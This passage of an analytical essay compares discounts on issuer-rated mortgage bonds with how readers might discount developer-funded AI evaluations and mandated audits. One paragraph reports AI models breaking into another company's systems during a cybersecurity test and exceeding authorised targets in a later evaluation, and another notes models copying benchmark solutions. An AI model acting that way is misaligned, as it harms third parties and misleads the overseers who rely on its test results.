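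Their explanation has a weakness. A bank that wants to prove the quality of its loans should keep the bottom slice, which takes losses first, because keeping AAA bonds is a weak signal. Unsold stock could also produce the same correlation, since a bank that makes more bonds will usually have more left over. But banks that had packaged the loans knew them better than most investors did, and a bank that expected AAA tranches to fail is unlikely to have kept more than its Tier 1 capital in them, even at a 20% risk weight. Erel and colleagues also found no support for theories that blamed the holdings on bad incentives. For these banks, the capital saving probably encouraged purchases that their managers already thought were safe.

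### Insurers that had promised 3%

Insurers face capital rules based on ratings too, and in the early 2000s many life insurers needed more yield. A Society of Actuaries article (2003) reports that annuities with a guaranteed minimum of 3% a year became popular just as yields on seven-year A-rated company bonds fell to 3.6%. An insurer that sold the annuity and bought the bond had 60 basis points a year for commissions, expenses and profit. A AAA tranche yielding 15 basis points more than the bond would have raised that margin by a quarter, without the extra capital required for a lower-rated bond.

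Later evidence casts doubt on the article's 2003 verdict that insurers had reacted with discipline. In *Final Demand for Structured Finance Securities*, Merrill, Nadauld and Strahan (2019) found that life insurers with larger unrealised losses from the fall in interest rates increased their holdings of highly rated securitised bonds. They attribute this to the capital rules, which ignored the concentration of these bonds' losses in slumps.

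All insurers could buy the same bonds and read the same ratings, so belief in the ratings alone doesn't explain why those with hidden losses bought more AAA tranches. But these insurers could have believed that AAA tranches almost never default and still have liked being paid for a risk that required no capital.

The Actuary's *The Waiting Game … Over?* reports that the average net yield on life and health insurers' investments rose from 5.48% in 2004 to 5.68% in 2007, and attributes the rise to their purchases of top-rated structured bonds. Market interest rates were also higher in 2007 than in 2004, so the bonds may explain only part of it.

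Insurers behave the same way in markets where early repayment and complex deals can't distort the result. According to Efing, Becker and Ivashina (2015) found that American insurers choose the higher-yielding bonds among company bonds with the same rating. *Insurance companies and the growth of corporate loans securitization* (2022) gives a similar explanation for insurers' purchases of investment-grade middle tranches in collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which are CDOs backed by company loans.

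Federal Reserve economists calculated that an insurer could cut its capital charge by a factor of ten if it packaged its loans to medium-sized companies into a CLO and bought every tranche, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Fed Researchers See Life Insurers Filling Up on Junk Assets* (2025). The insurer would own the same loans and bear the same losses, so this could be worthwhile even if everyone judged the loans and the ratings correctly.

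### Specialists below AAA, passive buyers above

The explanations so far assume that investors studied the bonds, but many AAA buyers may not have, and may have relied on others to question the ratings. Adelino suggests that this difference among investors explains why yields predicted downgrades of bonds rated below AAA but, in his data, not of AAA bonds.

Adelino relies on a 1993 model by Boot and Thakor, in which investors can pay to find out whether an issuer is good or bad. A good issuer gains by splitting its cash flows into a senior claim, which is worth much the same whoever issued it, and a junior claim, whose value depends heavily on the issuer. Informed investors buy the junior claim, and uninformed investors buy the senior one. Boot and Thakor assumed the senior claim was risk-free, but Adelino extends their argument to senior claims that can lose money.

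Suppose a deal has $100 million of loans, split into an $80 million senior tranche and a $20 million junior one. Half of all loan pools are good and half are bad, but they look the same without research. There is a 10% chance of a crash.

| | Good pool | Bad pool |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the pool in normal times | $2m | $8m |
| Loss on the pool in a crash | $15m | $28m |
| Average value of the senior tranche | $80.0m | $79.2m |
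| Average value of the junior tranche | $16.7m | $10.8m |

If nobody can tell the pools apart, the senior tranche sells for $79.6 million and the junior one for $13.75 million. At these prices, a buyer who researches the pools and buys only good ones gains $0.4 million on a senior tranche and $2.95 million on a junior one, before paying for the research. If the research costs $0.5 million, it is worthwhile for the junior buyer, but the senior buyer is better off choosing not to do it.

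The result depends on how much investors mind losing money in a crash, as Adelino acknowledges. The bad pool's senior tranche does worse only in the crash, when it loses $8 million. If a dollar in a crash is worth 2.8 times the crash's probability, as in the earlier example, the gain from researching the senior tranche rises from $0.4 million to $1.1 million, and the research becomes worthwhile. AAA buyers who priced crashes properly would therefore have had a reason to study the loans.

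Golub and Crum, whom Adelino quotes, wrote in 2009 that AAA investors had believed their bonds were "sufficiently 'out-of-the-money' to any reasonable estimate of model risk". In other words, investors thought the cushion was thick enough to protect them even if the agencies' models were badly wrong, so they saw no need for expertise. An investor who believed this could think the agencies were careless and still buy AAA bonds without any discount. The belief turned out to be roughly right for subprime deals but wrong for Alt-A deals, where average losses on the pool used up the whole cushion.

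Ammer and Clinton's *Good News Is No News?* (2004) provides evidence that, before the crisis, buyers of securitised bonds relied on the agencies more than other investors did. Across 819 downgrades of American asset-backed bonds from 1997 to 2003, the average bond lost almost 3% relative to the market in the month of its downgrade, compared with 1.27% in an earlier study of company bonds. If investors had already spotted the trouble, the downgrades should have moved prices less. Still, almost 40% of the downgraded bonds beat the market that month, so investors were not blindly following the agencies.

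Adelino says systematic data on who held which tranches are hard to find, but the data he collected fit the division. By late 2007, 99% of the privately issued MBS that Fannie Mae had bought were AAA. The Federal Home Loan Banks of San Francisco and Seattle, which lend to other banks, held about $7 billion and $2 billion of such bonds, nearly all of them AAA. Specialised mortgage funds and CDOs were among the buyers of lower-rated tranches. One such fund at Fidelity mostly bought government-backed bonds, but only about 20% of its other mortgage bonds were AAA.

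The cost of research can't explain why the biggest AAA buyers bought. According to a press report that Adelino cites, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought up to $424 billion of subprime MBS between 2004 and 2006. They could have paid for loan data and analysts many times over with well under one basis point of that amount. But they had other reasons to buy. In 2004 the government raised the share of affordable-housing loans they had to finance, and Adelino reports that they then began buying these bonds aggressively. They could also borrow below market rates because of their government ties, so even a narrow spread was profitable.

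Calling the CDOs informed buyers is also misleading. Their managers had the skill to judge a mortgage tranche, but the CDOs sold most of the risk to their own AAA investors and, as explained earlier, could profit from buying overrated bonds cheaply.

### Managers paid for yield

Investors without capital requirements could have a similar problem, because other people set their risk limits. As He and colleagues point out, pension fund managers wanted high returns but had to stay within those limits. When the limits were based on ratings, highly rated mortgage tranches were ideal for them.

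Suppose a manager with $1 billion may buy only AAA bonds, and clients compare the results with those of other AAA funds. Some tranches pay 15 basis points more than other AAA bonds, but each year there is a one-in-twenty chance that they lose 5%. On average, they leave clients 10 basis points a year worse off. Yet a manager who puts the whole fund into them earns an extra $1.5 million in nineteen years out of twenty, and has an 86% chance of getting through three years without a loss. A manager who refuses will look worse than competitors for most of a career. If the loss comes, most other funds will have it too, so the manager who bought may still keep the job.

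Rules of this kind also give investors who doubt a rating a reason to watch it after buying, because other investors may have to sell when it falls. In Ammer and Clinton's data, spreads widened by an average of 733 basis points on fixed-rate bonds that lost investment grade, against 159 on all downgraded fixed-rate bonds. Sales by funds that can't hold speculative-grade bonds could account for part of that jump. The news about those bonds was probably worse too, so the figures don't isolate the effect of forced selling.

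Managers working under similar limits still made different choices. Efing summarises research by Chernenko and colleagues on mutual funds and insurers, which found that more experienced managers, and those who had personally suffered severe losses, put less money into risky mortgages. Some managers resisted the pressure to earn more yield, and they may have been the ones who believed that large losses could happen.

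### Did the discount cost issuers or agencies anything?

A discount can discourage bad loans and generous ratings if it makes them unprofitable. The market's growth shows no sign that this happened. In Adelino's sample, issuance rose from $496 billion in 2003 to $1,080 billion in 2006, and the number of rated tranches rose from 8,574 to 18,206. These totals alone don't rule out an effect, because issuance might have grown even faster if buyers had trusted every rating.

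The discount was small compared with the income from a deal. AAA tranches made up 79% of the $881 million New Century deal described earlier. Paying an extra 13 basis points on them, the upper end of the likely premium for large issuers, would have cost about $900,000 a year. Homeowners' interest payments exceeded the deal's costs by about $18.6 million a year. That surplus had to cover losses as well as provide any profit, but an extra cost of about a twentieth of it was unlikely to stop the deal.

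The discount looks larger when compared with what issuers gained from a generous rating. He and colleagues estimate that a large issuer got up to $20 million more of a $1 billion deal rated AAA. If the issuer would otherwise have sold those bonds as BBB, paying 130 basis points more, it saved at most $260,000 a year. A premium of 6 to 13 basis points on $900 million of AAA bonds cost it between $540,000 and $1.2 million a year. On these figures, an issuer should have preferred stricter ratings if they would have removed the premium. But if the $20 million would otherwise have stayed in the unrated bottom slice, where buyers might want ten percentage points more, the generous rating saved $2 million a year, which was more than the premium cost.

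The premium did not seem to deter large issuers. Buyers charged it mainly from 2004 to 2006, while the gap between the AAA shares of large and small issuers' deals widened to its 2006 peak. The ten largest issuers kept more than half of the market throughout. He and colleagues conclude that the agencies gave large issuers unduly favourable ratings, which may have encouraged those issuers to sell worse loans. If the issuers did so, the premium was a cost of doing more business. Subprime lending had grown from $65 billion a year in the late 1990s to over $600 billion in 2006, and an issuer that insisted on good loans would have had fewer to sell.

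Investors' doubts would have hurt a rating agency only if they discounted that agency's ratings in particular and issuers responded by hiring a stricter one. Neither seems to have happened for AAA bonds. Nearly all of them had matching ratings from at least two agencies, so buyers could hardly discount one agency's ratings more than another's. An agency that tightened its standards would have lost fees immediately, while issuers would have kept any savings from the higher prices that its ratings later earned. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006.

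Capital rules gave buyers little reason to favour the stricter agency, since a AAA from any recognised agency earned the same risk weight. Basel II did include a safeguard. Efing explains that a bank had to use the lower rating if two agencies disagreed, and the middle one if there were three. But unpublished ratings didn't count, so an issuer that had obtained one AAA and one AA could lower the buyer's required capital by publishing only the AAA.

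The same rules also limited the size of the discount. When doubts pushed up the yield on a AAA tranche, it became more attractive to banks and insurers that needed yield and were short of capital. Their purchases would have pushed the price back up and reduced the extra yield issuers had to offer.

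## Would readers of AI evaluations paid for by developers discount them?

AI developers pay for, arrange or grant access to many of the tests of what their models can do and how safely they behave. These developer-commissioned evaluations resemble issuer-paid credit ratings, so readers have a similar reason to discount the results. Those readers include business customers choosing a model, investors in the developers, insurers, regulators and journalists. None of them buys the evaluation itself, so there is no yield to show whether they discount it.

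Their behaviour could still reveal a discount. An insurer might charge the same premium whether or not a model had passed its developer's tests. A customer might insist on a right to cancel, or try the model on the customer's own work before signing. A journalist or regulator might cite an independent score instead of the developer's. But these signs are ambiguous, as the yield gap was. A customer who runs its own tests may believe all the developer's scores and still want to know how the model handles legal contracts in Portuguese. Contracts and insurance policies are mostly private, so the public evidence is mainly about journalists and the organisations that run tests.

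### Two scores for one model

When OpenAI announced its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) made of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scores came from two different harnesses, the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

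ARC Prize had its results ready on launch day, so OpenAI had presumably given it early access. But ARC Prize decided what to publish, and it will show both scores, labelled, on its leaderboard. OpenAI therefore could not hide the 62.7% the way a bank could hide an unfavourable rating from buyers.

Journalists used the two numbers differently. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) led with the lower one. The software developer Simon Willison gave both on his blog and noted that most of the other scores were OpenAI's own. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* described the ARC result as third-party verification of a genuine jump. The outlet later admitted, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6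 Sol, without mentioning that Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

The mistake made a gain of 55 points look like one of 92. ARC Prize, an independent tester, had produced both numbers, so the mistake didn't come from trusting OpenAI over an independent source. These readers had access to the caveat and still repeated the simplest figure, much as some bond buyers looked only at the letter rating.

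Preferring the 62.7% doesn't show distrust of OpenAI either. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI had argued that the official harness understated what its models could do. It has a fair case, since the adapter relies on documented features that any of its customers can use. If Sol's 7.8% also tripled, to about 23%, the gain on the adapter would be about 77 points. Whatever they think of OpenAI's honesty, customers who plan to use those features should care more about the 99.9%, and those comparing companies on equal terms should use the 62.7%.

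### Signs that a reader can see

Bond buyers demanded higher yields when a visible sign made them wary, such as a dominant issuer in the boom or a missing rating. Readers of AI evaluations sometimes have no such sign. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems curated by the research organisation Epoch AI, on which earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had apparently told Epoch AI to keep this quiet until the day of the o3 announcement. Doubts about the result followed. Before the funding became public, even a reader who discounted every sponsored test had no reason to discount this one, whereas anyone buying a mortgage bond could know that the issuer had paid for the rating.

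Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of Astra's launch post and found that OpenAI had changed several scores within hours. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. On FrontierMath's hardest problems, the score of Fable 5.1, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Some changes were unfavorable to OpenAI, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a medical test. OpenAI said that it was correcting the figures to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often change in the last hours before a launch.

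The post also had a disclaimer that its scores were the maximum at any level of effort, meaning the highest across the settings for how long the model reasons. Picking the best of several results is a mild form of ratings shopping, and a reader can estimate what it is worth. Suppose six settings are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the six will on average exceed the true score by

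$$1.27\times 2\approx 2.5\ \text{points},$$

where 1.27 is the expected maximum of six draws from a standard normal distribution. A reader who knew this would subtract about 2.5.

Choosing the best setting hardly mattered for Astra. Its six scores with the Provider Adapter ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the score at maximum effort, so choosing the best setting added 1.3 points. Choosing the harness added 37 points, so a reader who corrected only for lucky runs would have missed almost all of the difference.

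Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the technical document published with Astra did not give the number of items in OpenAI's hallucination test. The 95% margin of error on a measured rate of 4.2% would be about 1.8 percentage points with 500 items and about 0.2 with 50,000. Readers who don't know how many items the test had can't judge whether a rival with 3% is really better. Like a missing rating, the missing figure gives a careful reader grounds for caution even if the published number is honest. Forlini thought the confusion could make it hard for customers and investors to tell which models are best, but her article doesn't report anyone who bought differently because of it.

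### Doctors and trials paid for by drug companies

To isolate doubt about the sponsor, researchers must show people the same study with different funders. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues did this by giving 269 American internists summaries of invented trials of invented drugs. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, each doctor read three summaries, which varied in scientific rigour and in whether they named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no one as the funder.

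Later researchers ran similar experiments elsewhere. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, used summaries of real industry-funded trials, all with favourable conclusions, and removed the drugs' names. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, invented an antipsychotic called vinquerine. The table compares disclosing the company's funding with mentioning no funder. The Kesselheim figure comes from a report by MDedge.

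| Study | Readers | Effect of disclosing industry funding |
|---|---|---|
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 269 American internists | 32% less likely to prescribe the drug |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | 354 French general practitioners | Confidence 0.2 points higher out of 10 (between 0.6 lower and 1.0 higher) |
| Tijdink and colleagues | 395 Dutch psychiatrists | Credibility 0.12 points lower out of 10 (between 0.47 lower and 0.28 higher) |

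The three results may be consistent, even though the American effect looks large and the other two look like zero. The 32% is a cut in the odds, so if half the doctors would otherwise have prescribed the drug, about 40% would do so after the disclosure. By the usual conversion, that is an effect of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The French study was planned to detect an effect of 0.5, so it could easily have missed one of 0.2. In the Dutch study, 0.2 standard deviations is about 0.4 points, which is just inside the range in the table. A small discount for industry funding fits all three studies, although they asked the doctors different things and no discount would fit the Dutch data slightly better.

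The American doctors also marked down rigorous and sloppy trials by about the same amount, as if an investor demanded an extra 20 basis points on every mortgage bond without reading a prospectus. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reported that the researchers disliked this result and thought a trial's rigour should matter more to its credibility than who paid. The Incidental Economist defends the doctors on the grounds that a summary can't show whether a company withheld data or never published its failed trials, so if companies do this more often than other funders, a flat deduction is reasonable even for a study that looks excellent.

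The Dutch psychiatrists agreed that a drug company can influence study results, with an average score of 8.0 out of 10, yet disclosure hardly changed how they rated the study they were given. They found the trial less credible when the new drug beat the old one (4.29) than when it didn't (5.10), whoever had paid for it. Readers of AI evaluations might likewise doubt a surprisingly high score without thinking about its sponsor.

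Doubt may not change what people do, either. Summarising earlier research, *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* reports that disclosing industry funding lowers people's trust in research, but that patients don't seem substantially less likely to enrol in trials with such conflicts of interest. None of these experiments tested readers of AI evaluations. A company reading one can try the model before buying it, whereas a doctor can't rerun a drug trial.

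### When checking is worth the trouble

Buyers of AAA tranches had little to gain from investigating, but a customer choosing a model for ordinary work has more to gain. ARC Prize's run of Astra on the Standard harness at maximum effort cost $26,098. Suppose a company could test rival models on its own tasks for the same amount and had a 10% chance of finding one worth 20% more to it. The expected gain would be 2% of its annual spending on models, so the test would pay for itself if that spending exceeded about $1.3 million.

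On these invented odds, large customers would check published scores and small ones would rely on them. This fits the bond evidence, in which AAA yields were informative mainly in the largest deals. But small customers can try a model on a handful of tasks in an afternoon, whereas small bond buyers had to wait years to see how good a mortgage pool was.

Organisations that test many models can spread the cost further, and one has already caught a problem before a developer acted on it. In February 2026, OpenAI gave up on the test SWE-bench Verified because models had seen some of its problems during training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer test of programming skill built by Scale AI, but withdrew the recommendation on 8 July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the newer test's tasks were broken. By then, according to The Decoder's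 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew its support in the same week that it released GPT-5.6 Sol. Self-interest might explain the timing, but it is a less likely explanation because Artificial Analysis had already rejected the test for a different fault. Both organisations rejected the test because of its faults, whoever had paid for the results, so the case is weak evidence of distrust in developers.

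An independent rerun can reassure readers too much. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a rerun that reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported for its GPT-5.4 model. OpenAI had reported the results accurately, but the test was broken. Matching ratings from two agencies had the same weakness when both relied on the same data and the same assumptions about house prices. Readers couldn't correct the score by discounting it, because a task that rejects correct answers makes a model look worse than it is, while a copied solution makes it look better.

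Checking is much harder for safety. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's launch post for Astra describes a new evaluation, designed after this incident, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Sol, without the safeguards used in its commercial version, did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. A trial on ordinary work would tell a customer almost nothing about this. If a model has no failures in *n* independent attempts, the highest failure rate *p* consistent with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

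$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After a hundred attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after ten thousand it could be 0.03%. Even at the lower rate, a customer whose AI agents attempted a million such tasks a year could face up to 300 failures. To improve on the developer's evidence, the customer would need to run thousands of attempts against realistic simulated targets.

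Customers may also have little reason to check safety results themselves, because the victim of a failure could be someone else, as Hugging Face was, whereas holders of an AAA tranche bore their own losses. The condition behind the weak scrutiny of AAA bonds therefore seems to hold for safety results but not for everyday capability. Insurers might be the exception, since one that covered a thousand users of the same model would bear many of the losses and could spread the cost of testing across those users.

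### Audits that the law requires

Regulators let banks hold less capital against AAA-rated bonds, so a AAA rating was useful to a bank even if the bank doubted it. New laws may make AI audits useful in a similar way. In July 2026, Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Fox 32 Chicago, *New Illinois laws in 2027*, late November). From 2028, developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

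According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor's report must address whether the developer has substantially complied with its own published safety framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also stresses that the audits hold companies to their own standards. A developer can make a clean report easier to get by promising less, as banks could adjust a deal until it just qualified for AAA. Readers will be able to compare the frameworks, but they will see only a "high-level summary" of each audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. Because the developer has to hire the auditor, that presumably rules out shareholdings but not the audit fee, which leaves a form of the issuer-pays model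 in place.

Developers will therefore need audits regardless of what readers think of them. But the capital rules rewarded bond buyers, while Illinois puts its duties and fines on developers, who are the sellers. A customer gains from the audit only if someone else, perhaps a court, an insurer or the customer's own regulator, accepts it as proof that the customer took care. If that became common, a company could refuse to buy an unaudited model even if it thought the audit worthless.

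California is regulating the auditors through two bills that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence. A state agency could investigate auditors and remove them from the registry, according to a CalMatters digest of AB 1405 from before the signing. Removal would punish a lax auditor directly, which the discount on mortgage bonds did not do to the rating agencies. But registration could make readers less careful if they treat all registered auditors as equally good, as the capital rules treated the rating agencies.

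The federal arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors, and a board committee to review the audits. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire their external auditors by 31 December and aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. So the first required reader of these audits will be the developer's own board, which has an obvious interest in the company passing.

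Even the state rules may change. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding new duties on third-party auditing. One of its sponsors proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand. As of early December, Congress had not settled the matter.

### How large a discount to expect

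The best argument that readers will discount these evaluations is that they can quickly learn whether the evaluations are accurate. Buyers of mortgage bonds in 2005 had to wait two or three years to find out whether their suspicions were right, and by then they owned the bonds. Forlini published her comparison the day after Astra's launch, and a customer disappointed by a model can often switch to another within weeks. A developer that exaggerates also has to sell its next release to the same customers. Readers' doubts should therefore be better informed than bond buyers' were, at least about capabilities that show up in daily use.

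However, the bond buyers were professionals with large sums at stake, and during the boom they still asked for only a small premium on a large issuer's AAA tranches. Many readers of AI evaluations have less money at risk and less time. The doctors, who are trained to read research, discounted sponsored trials little or not at all.

For safety results, the second argument looks stronger, because customers learn quickly only from failures they can see. Readers will most likely discount clean safety results slightly until a public failure, then heavily, even when the developer tested honestly. For capability scores, readers who care will probably use a different test instead of adjusting the developer's number. These are predictions by analogy, and the ARC and SWE-bench cases provide no data on what customers paid or insurers charged.

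Researchers could test this directly by repeating the Kesselheim experiment with corporate buyers. They could show the buyers the same safety report, varying only whether the developer, a government or a customer had paid for it, and ask what contract terms they would want. Share prices may eventually help too. Anthropic registered for a stock-market listing in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Once the shares trade, researchers can see whether the price falls when an outside test contradicts the company's own. But a share price reflects much more than one evaluation, so it would be a cruder measure of doubt than the spread between two tranches with the same rating.
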